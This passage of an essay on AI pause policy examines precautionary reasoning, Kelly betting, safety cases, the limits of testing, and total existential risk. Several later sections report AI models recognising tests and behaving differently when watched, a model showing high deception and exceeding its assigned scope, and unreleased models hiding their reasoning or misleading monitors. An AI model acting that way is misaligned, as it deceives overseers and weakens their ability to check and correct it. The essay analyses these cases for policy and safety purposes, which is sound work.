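A rule might ban any activity that could lead to catastrophe through a "scientifically plausible mechanism". Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* discusses a formulation close to this. Such a rule would ban superintelligence, and probably a strictly enforced moratorium too, since an airstrike on a rogue data centre could plausibly start a nuclear war. A rule with a higher bar, such as credible evidence of at least a several per cent chance of extinction, might ban superintelligence but not the moratorium. So an advocate who relies on Steel's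 principle needs some evidence that a pause is much less dangerous than what it would prevent. Efficiency also matters, so a ban lasting decades would be justified only if a less burdensome measure, such as Amodei's slower pace, wouldn't protect people well enough.

### The gambler who stakes everything

Scott Alexander also argues for caution, but from a lesson about betting instead of a principle about evidence. His Astral Codex Ten essay *Kelly Bets On Civilization* starts with a case against caution, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example of the campaigners who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They felt sure they were saving the world, but by making nuclear power slow and expensive they pushed countries towards fossil fuels and helped to cause climate change. Alexander agrees, and he thinks excessive review has done similar harm in medical research and housing, but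 he still wants to treat AI differently.

His reason is the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of their money a gambler should stake on a favourable bet that they can make repeatedly:

f = p − q/b

Here *p* is the chance of winning, *q* is the chance of losing, *b* is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins, and *f* is the fraction of the gambler's money to stake. Alexander imagines a slightly psychic gambler who calls a coin correctly 75 per cent of the time and doubles the money staked with each correct call. Then *p* is 0.75, *q* is 0.25 and *b* is 1, so *f* is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the gambler should stake half of their money each time.

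Staking everything gives the higher average return. Each flip turns a dollar into an average of $1.50, so a gambler who starts with $1,000 and stakes it all on each of 20 flips will end with an average of about $3.3 million. But that average comes from a 0.3 per cent chance of having about $1 billion and a 99.7 per cent chance of having nothing. A gambler who stakes half each time multiplies their money by 1.5 with each win and halves it with each loss. If they win 15 of the 20 flips, the expected number, the $1,000 becomes about $13,700.

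Better odds only delay ruin for a gambler who stakes everything on every bet. If the chance of surviving each bet is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* bets is *p*ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows unless *p* is exactly 1.

| Chance of winning each bet | Still solvent after 5 bets | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24% | 0.3% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

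Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets that societies should nearly always take. Leaded petrol and thalidomide turned out badly, but people recovered and went on to make better bets. In his view, a technology that could destroy the world is different because pursuing it means betting everything. If a civilisation tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well, a few will cause accidents and the rest will make everyone richer. If it tries ten like AI with the same odds, its chance of surviving them all is 1 in 1,024.

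The analogy works well for a civilisation that keeps taking such gambles. If AI companies released 70 ever more capable models, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all would be about half. (In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because surviving one model would be some evidence about the next.) It is less clear what the formula implies for a single gamble. Taken literally, it rules out staking everything unless success is certain, but Alexander doesn't go that far. He accepts that the first vaccination had a minute chance of producing a pathogen that killed everybody, but he doesn't think that was a reason to refuse it. So the formula alone can't show whether a risk of 10 per cent, or of 0.1 per cent, is too high.

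It also assumes that whatever the gambler doesn't stake is safe, but humanity faces other risks while it decides about AI. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that the relatively safe and stable world most Americans grew up in is ending anyway, and that there is "no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". He adds that AI could help with other existential risks. In the gambler's terms, a thief might take everything on any night even if the gambler turns down the bet, while winning it might pay for a guard. At the invented background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, sitting out for a century would be about as dangerous as a single 10 per cent gamble, although sitting out for ten years would be only about a tenth as dangerous. Alexander partly accepts this, and calls a world in which nobody ever tries to create AI, "until we die of something else a century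 or two later", pretty depressing.

### Not knowing the odds

Cowen's main argument is that nobody can foresee the consequences of AI, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era could foresee theirs. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He also thinks that arguing at length about the future tends to make people too gloomy, because it is much easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it might all hold together. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

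Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He looks for a better argument in Cowen's essay and considers three candidates.

Perhaps Cowen means that new inventions have never yet killed humanity, so the risk must be low unless somebody shows otherwise. But the record depends on what one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped people out, but Alexander says that in all of the dozen or so cases where a more intelligent species succeeded its ancestors, the ancestors died out. Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of very many possible futures. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is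 to kill everybody, wouldn't make the risk 1 per cent. Finally, Cowen may mean that people are entitled to ignore a danger until somebody proves it. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid outbreak, doctors assured the public there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet done the research.

These replies succeed against the argument as Alexander states it. Ignorance doesn't support a low estimate, but it doesn't support a high one either, and Alexander is less careful about this. He says someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, but that answer also depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which is the objection he himself makes to counting scenarios. His estimate of a 33 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction has to rest on the particular arguments about AI, as he would agree.

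Cowen expects a great deal of disruption and doesn't say that everything will be fine. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. Alexander's reply doesn't address part of Cowen's case for going ahead, which is that if the stable world is ending anyway, the choice is between upheaval with the benefits of AI and upheaval without them. Cowen also thought in 2023 that waiting would let China catch up and that no international agreement was available. This reasoning isn't fallacious, but it depends on forecasts about China, diplomacy and whether AI will do more good than harm. Cowen is surprisingly confident in these forecasts, given his view that nobody can predict what AI will bring.

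Cowen has another complaint, which doesn't depend on forecasting AI. According to the episode summary in his *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks the worriers are too ready to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. This is also a worry about irreversible loss, because power that a state acquires in an emergency can be hard to take back.

### The cost of each mistake

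When we can't tell whether a danger is real, we can still ask which mistake would be worse. Scientists usually take more care to avoid false alarms than to avoid missing a real effect, since a false finding can mislead other researchers for years. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many writers on precaution think regulators should do the reverse, because wrongly believing that a substance is safe may be disastrous.

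Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has long applied similar reasoning to AI. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggested that people try not to build potentially ruinous machines, "at least while the degree of their apocalyptic tendencies is ambiguous". Four years later, many people around her worried more about excessive or clumsy regulation, and Grace (2026) replied in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the stakes of overregulation are "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". She thinks regulation that goes wrong would very often just slow AI down by accident, which she counts as a small mistake. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time.

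Grace gives no figures, but simple arithmetic shows when her claim holds. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe if nobody pauses, and *s* the share of that chance that a pause would remove. Let *L* be the loss from such a catastrophe and *D* the ordinary losses from the delay. If the pause adds no other existential risk, it is worth having when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *D*. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent and *L* is a thousand times *D*. The pause is then worth having if it removes more than a hundredth of the danger. If the stakes are that unequal, Grace is right that even a clumsy pause could be a good bet.

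If the pause also raises the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes by an amount *e*, it is worthwhile only if *p* × *s* is greater than *e* + *D*/*L*. A very large *L* makes the ordinary losses from delay almost irrelevant, as Grace says, but it does not reduce *e*.

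## What guarantee of safety could be demanded

Most proposals for a halt would end it once there was good enough evidence that AI was safe. They differ on how good the evidence would have to be, and none of the main ones gives a figure. Without a figure, someone who would go ahead at a 1 per cent risk of extinction and someone who would insist on one in a million can both say they want to be confident first.

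### The standards in the proposals

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) contains at least two standards. It says developers should build powerful systems only when people are confident that the results will be good and the risks "manageable". The more a system could affect the world, the stronger that confidence should be, so a superintelligence would need far better evidence than a chatbot. The letter also calls for safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is close to the standard for a criminal conviction. But its footnote to that phrase cites principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". A system with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster might meet the OECD's standard if its benefits were large enough, but it would hardly be safe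 beyond a reasonable doubt.

The statement of October 2025 makes lifting the prohibition depend on agreement among scientists. They could all agree that the risk was one in a thousand and still disagree about whether that counted as safe. Signatories seem to have had different standards in mind. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes the proposal as a requirement for "adequate safety measures" and not a ban in the usual sense. Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House security official, says developers must know that the technology "cannot escape human control". Taken literally, Bengio's and Wolfsthal's standards rule out any remaining risk, whereas Russell's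 wording allows some.

The statement's other condition, strong public support, is about consent rather than safety, since the public could refuse a safe system or accept a dangerous one. The two conditions may still be linked in practice, because 64 per cent of Americans in the institute's poll said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

Barnett and Scher want "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk. In *Stop!* (2026), Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wants "clear evidence that the systems are safe" before anyone builds AI that rapidly improves itself. He thinks researchers are nowhere near having that evidence, but he admits that nobody knows for sure whether such systems would take control. So he would halt development on uncertain evidence of danger and resume it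 only on much stronger evidence of safety. This is consistent if going ahead too soon is a far worse mistake than waiting too long.

| Standard | What people would have to show | Proof or a tolerable probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter, main text | Confidence in good effects and manageable risks | Tolerable probability, stricter for more powerful systems |
| 2023 letter, on safety protocols | Safety beyond a reasonable doubt | Close to proof |
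| 2025 statement | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public support | Depends on what scientists count as safe |
| Barnett and Scher | Justified confidence that there is no catastrophic risk | Strong evidence, or proof if "no risk" is meant literally |
| Ralston | Clear evidence of safety | Strong evidence, with no stated threshold |

### Why nobody can rule out a takeover

Programmers can sometimes prove that a program will never do a particular thing, such as divide by zero. To do so, they need an exact description of the forbidden behaviour and of every input the program could receive. Nobody has an exact description of "taking control from humanity", and a widely used AI system could receive almost any input. Training also produces hundreds of billions of numbers or more, rather than a program that people can read and reason about. Scher and colleagues write that nobody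 can say with certainty why a system made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

Developers therefore test their systems, but no finite number of tests can rule out behaviour that the tests didn't cover. At best, tests put a limit on how common it is. If a system gets through *n* trials without a failure, a statistical rule of thumb gives about 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. So 3,000 trials without a failure support a rate below one in a thousand, but a system that carried out a million tasks a day could still fail nearly a thousand times daily.

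Even this limit holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet. Trials can't fairly sample takeover situations, because the most important ones are those in which the system has a real chance of succeeding, and nobody would want to create one as a test.

A system may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found that the model often recognised tests. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

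Some invented figures show why. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, and an aligned system would pass a certain test 99 per cent of the time. If a misaligned system can't recognise the test and passes only 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if a misaligned system recognises the test and passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.6 per cent. A failure in that case would still raise it to about 36 per cent.

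### Numerical limits and safety cases

Other dangerous industries don't offer guarantees either, and their regulators tolerate some probability of serious failure. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe expect the maker of an airliner to show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft has a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world has roughly 400 reactors, so if each only just met that benchmark, we would expect a damaged core somewhere about every 25 years.

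Engineers calculate whether an airliner meets the limit, because flying it for a billion hours would take more than 114,000 years. They know from tests and experience how often each part fails, and they add backups. If two independent controls each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find out what the calculation missed.

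Most of the usual engineering methods for showing that a system is safe are unavailable for superintelligence. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates. If one copy of a model monitors another, both may have the same flaw, so the monitor isn't an independent backup. Unlike a mechanical part, a misaligned system might also look for weaknesses in its safeguards, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to investigate the failure. So a regulator who set a risk limit of, say, one in 10,000 would have no good way to check whether a system met it.

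A safety case might suit AI better. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required one from operators of offshore oil and gas platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which 167 people died. The operator starts with a broad safety claim, divides it into narrower claims and gives evidence for each, so an inspector can see which step to challenge.

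The broad claim for an advanced AI system might be that it won't take over if its developer uses it as described. The developer could argue that the system is too weak to take over, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try.

Weakness is probably the easiest of these to support with tests, but developers lose that argument as their systems improve. OpenAI lost it for cyberattacks in August 2026, when it said that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had "critical" abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had not shown that the model was that dangerous, but it took these precautions because it couldn't show otherwise. Once a system may be strong enough to do great harm, the developer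 has to rely on safeguards or on the system's good intentions, and both are harder to assess if the system recognises tests.

Another weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the document was full of errors and the people responsible for it had assumed all along that the aircraft was safe. An AI company's safety case would need readers willing and able to reject it.

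### Nobody can guarantee the alternative either

Critics say some advocates of a pause ask for more than anyone could provide. Bailey (2023), a science journalist, argues in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* that the 2023 letter's standard amounts to "a requirement for nearly perfect foresight". He lists earlier prophets of doom who were wrong. Bertrand Russell said in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Bailey would rather let developers learn by trial and error, as OpenAI said it was doing by releasing weaker systems before stronger ones.

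Bailey overstates what the letter asks for, since people are often confident without having anything like perfect foresight. Ehrlich's forecast was wrong, but failed predictions of extinction are weaker evidence, because anyone who looks back at them is living in a world where they didn't come true, however reasonable they were. Bertrand Russell gave humanity a one in four chance of surviving, so its survival does little to show he was wrong. Still, if people are as bad at foresight as Bailey thinks, that counts against confident predictions that a pause would be safe as well as confident predictions of doom.

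Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone alive today will die anyway without some great advance in medicine. That point is about individuals, but humanity isn't safe without superintelligence either. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to pull the trigger is perfectly safe.

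A catastrophe is possible with or without a pause, so a rule that allows only options certain to avoid catastrophe would forbid both pausing and continuing. Applying the rule only to AI decides the question against AI before anyone looks at the evidence. A critic of the pause could bias the decision the other way by asking its supporters to prove that no war or pandemic will end humanity during a pause.

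This is a good objection to demanding certainty, but it doesn't show that the two risks are similar in size. Someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 10 per cent and the background risk at 0.1 per cent a year can stop demanding a guarantee and still favour a ten-year pause, if it would cut the AI risk by more than about one percentage point.

Supporters of a pause reply that the burden of proof falls on AI companies, because whoever creates a new danger should have to show that it is acceptable. Stuart Russell points out that the developers say their own technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction, and he asks whether adequate safety measures are "too much to ask". This argument has considerable merit, because the companies chose to take the risk and most of the people who would bear it never agreed to it. The companies also know the most about their systems,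 can best afford the tests and stand to profit.

Medicine also puts the burden of proof on the developer. A drug company has to show regulators that its product works and is safe enough, even though some patients may die of their illness before the trials are over. But regulators don't ask for certainty, and they weigh a drug's risks against the illness it treats. They will approve a drug with terrible side effects for a deadly cancer and refuse the same drug for headaches. A similar rule for AI would require developers to show that going ahead is less dangerous than waiting. That rule is compatible with both Bostrom's point about symmetry and Russell's about responsibility.

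The two points conflict when the evidence is too poor to show anything, because whoever has the burden of proof then loses. If no test can distinguish a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one, developers cannot meet their burden, and a pause meant to be temporary will last until somebody invents a better test or abandons the rule.

### Deciding as the test results come in

Bostrom models how a developer might proceed when safety tests are informative but far from conclusive. At the start, a system is ready to launch and nobody knows how dangerous it is. The chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and the developer initially treats these levels as equally likely. Safety work then reduces the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. The developer runs a new test each time the risk has fallen by 20 per cent of its value at the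 previous test. The probability of failing a test equals the risk at that moment, so a system with a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe has a 40 per cent chance of failing that test.

The average of the seven starting levels is 50 per cent. By the first test, safety work has brought this down to 40 per cent. The developer then updates this estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A pass makes the lower levels more likely and reduces the estimated risk to about 24 per cent, while a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. Safety work continues until the next test, and at each point the developer chooses whether to launch or wait.

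The best strategy in this model is to decide when to launch based on test results rather than set a date in advance. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's scenarios the average delay is short but greater than zero, and the launch typically comes within a year or two unless the system was very dangerous to begin with. A developer who can test does better than one who has the same doubts but no tests, sometimes by launching sooner and sometimes by launching a safer system.

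The tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at finer distinctions. The table below shows the results of five tests on three systems. As in Bostrom's model, the risk falls by a fifth between consecutive tests.

| Risk at the first test | Chance of passing the first test | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 71% |
| 20% | 80% | 48% |
| 80% | 20% | 1.4% |

Five passes in a row practically rule out the system that started at 80 per cent but, as Bostrom acknowledges, barely help to distinguish the other two. Tests like these can't settle whether to launch for anyone whose limit is between 10 and 20 per cent, let alone one in a thousand.

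The model also favours the tests by assuming that dangerous systems fail them more often, an assumption Apollo couldn't make about GPT-6 Astra. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at recognising tests, a string of passes could lead the developer to launch one of them. Bostrom adds that testing has value only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

### What tests settled in 2026

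OpenAI did act on its results that autumn, confirming on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions honestly.

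OpenAI's cancelled launch shows that tests can still catch a decline in safety, and that a company under heavy commercial pressure can still act on the results. It also shows that safety doesn't improve as steadily as in Bostrom's model, where the risk only falls. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the model before it, but the next version did worse on the same kind of test. A company that keeps building more capable systems may have to start its safety work again with each one.

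The failure of GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative than the success of GPT-6 Astra. Deception by a model that may be under observation is fairly direct evidence of a problem, whereas a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. Even a clear failure doesn't provide the number that a tolerable-probability standard needs, because nobody can convert "more deceptive than its predecessor" into a chance of extinction.

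OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August. It says it did so once new safety and security requirements were in place, after improving the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. This is a small example of a pause that ended when stated conditions were met, without proof of safety, though OpenAI set those conditions itself. The company has been vaguer about what would make it stop again. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI would hold back from scaling up if it could no longer monitor its models well enough, until it regained "enough confidence", but he did not say how much confidence that would require.

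By November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies' strongest unreleased models could meet any reasonable safety standard. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. One researcher expected that systems smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. No test results have been published to support these anonymous accounts, but they come from people who have seen the systems.

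Some of those insiders suggested keeping the most powerful models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face break-in, which involved unreleased models, supports that. A standard that applies only at release would come too late to prevent some of the danger. Ralston and the MIRI researchers would apply their standard before development goes any further. But nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so permission to train it would have to rest on evidence from weaker systems, which may behave quite differently.

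## The objection that a pause changes every risk, not one

The total-risk objection starts from the effects a pause could have on other risks. Suppose researchers found a test that could tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one, and every government agreed to wait until a system passed it. People would still face other dangers during the wait, and the pause could affect the chance of nuclear war, the spread of tools for making pathogens and the search for defences against them.

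The objection is most persuasive when critics accept most of what advocates of a pause believe. Superintelligence may be the biggest danger humanity faces, and extra time may well reduce it. But an aligned superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, which will continue, and may grow, until someone builds one. Enforcing the pause could also create new dangers, such as a war over a secret data centre. An advocate who counts only the reduction in AI risk leaves out both of these effects.

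People who raise the objection may be making any of three claims:

- The case for a pause is incomplete until somebody has counted its effects on other existential risks.
- Nobody knows whether a pause would raise or lower the total.
- A pause would raise the total.

If a critic objects that the case for a pause leaves out other risks, an advocate can answer by estimating how a pause would affect them. Uncertainty in those estimates doesn't by itself make the direction of the overall effect unknown. The ranges of plausible benefits and harms also have to overlap. If a pause would cut AI risk by between 2 and 10 percentage points and raise other risks by between 0.1 and 1, it would lower total risk, though by an uncertain amount. A critic who says that a pause would raise total risk needs as much evidence as an advocate who says it would lower it. This claim is easy to confuse with the objection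 that the case is incomplete, since both start from the point that AI isn't the only danger.

### Cures that do harm

In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) and their colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis collected cases in which American efforts to protect health and the environment created new dangers. They describe controls on air pollution that produced hazardous solid waste, and bans on dangerous chemicals that led to even riskier substitutes. They call the danger a policy sets out to reduce the "target risk" and the danger it creates or worsens the "countervailing risk."

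The case studies lead up to a closing chapter called *Resolving Risk Tradeoffs* and include pesticides, fuel economy and the schizophrenia drug clozapine. Clozapine helps some patients when other drugs have not, but it occasionally destroys the white blood cells that fight infection, which can be fatal. Regular blood tests let doctors stop the drug in time, so most patients get the benefit without this harm. A trade-off between two risks can therefore be a reason to look for a better precaution instead of giving up on precautions.

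A pause on AI has the same structure, with superintelligence as the target risk and war, pandemics and other threats as countervailing risks. In other fields, however, regulators can often count both the injuries a measure prevents and the injuries it causes. Airbags saved many adults and killed some children, and engineers changed the design after the deaths appeared in accident records. No one will ever have a record of past human extinctions to consult, so both sides of the AI dispute have to compare estimates.

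Cass Sunstein, who wrote a preface to the Harvard book, later developed this line of thought into an attack on the precautionary principle. He argues that a strict version forbids every option. If people must avoid anything that might cause serious harm, they can't build nuclear power stations, because of the risk of accidents, but they can't do without them, because burning coal instead also kills people. They can't grow genetically modified crops, which might damage ecosystems, or ban them, which might leave people hungry.

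Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appears to give advice only because people look at some dangers and ignore others. They notice dangers that are easy to picture, and they mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. They tend to trust whatever seems natural, and they forget that interfering with one part of a system disturbs the rest. A critic could say this explains the appeal of a pause, since films have made a robot takeover easy to picture, while nobody will notice the missed gain if a pandemic happens that superintelligence might have prevented. But the same habits could make people neglect the danger from AI, because most people remember Covid and nobody has ever seen a superintelligence.

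The usual reply to Sunstein is Steel's requirement of consistency, which says that a precaution must itself pass the test it applies. Whether a pause passes depends partly on which harms the test counts. A rule against causing a catastrophe would count a war that began with an attack on a data centre, but not a pandemic that an unbuilt superintelligence might have stopped. Many people would accept this distinction, because a company that builds a dangerous machine seems more responsible for the result than a government that declines to build one that might prevent a disaster. But the distinction does not affect total existential risk, which includes the end of humanity whether someone causes it or fails to prevent it.

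It is hard to know, though, whether a superintelligence that was never built would have saved humanity. A pause would be to blame for a pandemic that ended humanity only if, without the pause, the superintelligence would have arrived in time, been aligned, had owners who put it to work on the problem, and succeeded where everything else failed. If each of these had an even chance, given the ones before it, the pause would be to blame in only one such pandemic in sixteen. These chances are invented, and someone confident about alignment would choose higher ones. But it would be wrong to attribute the whole background risk to the pause.

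### Three writers who would go ahead

Bostrom states the objection most carefully. He writes that an aligned superintelligence could advise on the likely consequences of major decisions, help states coordinate to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. Without it, he argues, humanity faces a continuing existential risk that "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies arrive. But his paper compares futures with and without superintelligence by the life expectancy of people now alive, so on total existential risk it mostly supports the claim that the case for a pause is incomplete.

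Bostrom also argues that the risks of a pause depend on when it begins. AI systems a little weaker than superintelligence might spread the ability to make bioweapons, fill the skies with autonomous drones or raise the stakes between rival states enough to start a major war. If developers pause at that stage, humanity faces these dangers without a superintelligence that might defend against them, so Bostrom thinks such a pause should be short. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, has a similar worry about AI and biological weapons, but notes that it can also be a reason to pause earlier, before such systems exist. That option may be partly gone by late 2026.

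Tyler Cowen goes further in a November 2023 Bloomberg column, which Advisor Perspectives republished, and calls AI "more likely to lower than to raise net existential risks". He argues that humanity already faces many such risks and needs better science to limit them, and that powerful AI is one way to improve science. He grants that AI may help terrorists make a bioweapon, but says the internet has already made that a major worry and that AI may also help develop defences and cures. He also admits that nobody has a scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers the total risk. His evidence supports only that admission, so his claim that AI will probably lower the total is a bet based on his preference for "more intelligence and science".

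The column also describes AI as no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, stray asteroids or nuclear war. Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If AI were only as dangerous as volcanoes and asteroids, people would have little to fear from it, but a superintelligence that removed those natural dangers would also barely reduce total existential risk. Cowen's argument requires a large danger that AI would reduce. The obvious candidate is engineered pandemics, but there AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

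Another of Cowen's reasons for thinking the danger from AI is small is that few seasoned traders are betting on turmoil and falling share prices. If traders expected AI to end the world, he says, they could probably profit from such bets beforehand. This is weak evidence, because extinction could come without a profitable period before it. If it counts at all, it also counts against the other half of his case, since traders don't seem to expect a war or pandemic to end the world either.

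He would rather ask "We're not going to stop AI, so what should we do?" than ask for the probability of doom. His premise looked more plausible in 2023 than it does now that the heads of the leading companies have called for a slower pace. His advice to think at the margin is good, but it doesn't favour going ahead. Thinking about a pause at the margin means asking whether one more year of waiting would reduce AI risk by more than it added to other risks.

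In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written in 2023 while he was working on safety at OpenAI, Aaronson estimated a chance of about 2 per cent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He saw a similar chance, "maybe even a higher one", that it would play a central part in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at much more than 2 per cent, from causes such as nuclear war, runaway climate change and ecosystem collapse. He didn't think AI had lowered this. On balance he favoured going ahead, "with extreme caution".

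Aaronson's two chances roughly cancel if they are equal, but they compare a world that has an AI race with one that never does, and a temporary pause is a different choice. Suppose a five-year pause would halve the 2 per cent chance of extinction, and AI's chances to rescue humanity are spread evenly over a century. The pause would then remove one percentage point of risk and give up a twentieth of the chance of rescue, or 0.1 points, so a person could accept both estimates and still favour the pause.

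### Never building it at all

The calculation changes if a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence is "a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk". The essay predicts that a pause now would lead to that outcome, because investors would lose interest and progress would be hard to restart.

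The claim about never building superintelligence is less controversial than it sounds. An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction, so permanently failing to develop such a promising technology could arguably count as one. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, say it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. How much risk is worth taking to avoid this is partly a question of values. The essay's case against a pause therefore depends mostly on its prediction that a pause would be permanent.

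Katja Grace finds it hard to understand the fear that a pause might never end, and compares it to a person on fire not wanting the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it. This is a good reply to the fear that people will lose interest, but a weaker one to the fear that a world government set up to enforce the ban might refuse to lift it.

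The boldest claim that a pause raises total existential risk comes from Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator*, which is based on *If Nobody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, a book credited to Sean Hastings and the AI model Grok. The calculator compares a "pause scenario" with an "open scenario" and includes nuclear, biological and nanotechnological risks as well as AI. At the settings shown, superintelligence arrives in about 22 years with a pause and about 8 without one, and the pause scenario has a 99.7 per cent chance that a misaligned superintelligence destroys humanity.

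That figure follows from the calculator's assumptions. It assumes that a pause would drive development into 12 secret laboratories that share nothing. Each has a 38 per cent chance of causing doom, and all 12 must avoid it for the world to survive, which has a probability of 0.62¹², or about 0.3 per cent. The open scenario has 30 laboratories, each with an 8 per cent chance of causing doom, but one success is enough to save everyone because the successful laboratory tells the others how it was done. Adding laboratories therefore increases the danger during a pause but reduces it in the open scenario.

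If one failure could also be fatal in the open scenario, the chance of doom there would be 1 − 0.92³⁰, or about 92 per cent. If inspectors found all but one of the secret laboratories, the chance in the pause scenario would be 38 per cent. The calculator illustrates a real possibility, that a poorly enforced ban would leave only secretive and careless developers building advanced AI. But it provides no evidence that a pause would have this result.

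### The argument from order

In a 2023 interview, Bostrom said he would like AI to arrive before any radical revolution in biotechnology. Humanity has to survive three dangerous transitions without a superintelligence's help if advanced synthetic biology comes first, then molecular nanotechnology (which would build things atom by atom), and then superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help people handle the other two safely, so humanity has to survive only one without its help.

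McAleese calls this strategy "reordering" and says its main drawback is that the simplest way to put superintelligence first is to hurry, which leaves less time to solve the alignment problem. The table shows how this could cancel the benefit. Its figures are invented, and it treats the dangers as independent of one another.

| Course of events | Risk from superintelligence | Risk from biotechnology | Risk from nanotechnology | Total |
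|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence comes last, after time to prepare | 10% | 3% | 3% | 15.3% |
| Developers hurry, so superintelligence comes first | 16% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| People slow all three, and superintelligence still comes first | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| The same, but superintelligence removes only half of the later dangers | 10% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 12.7% |

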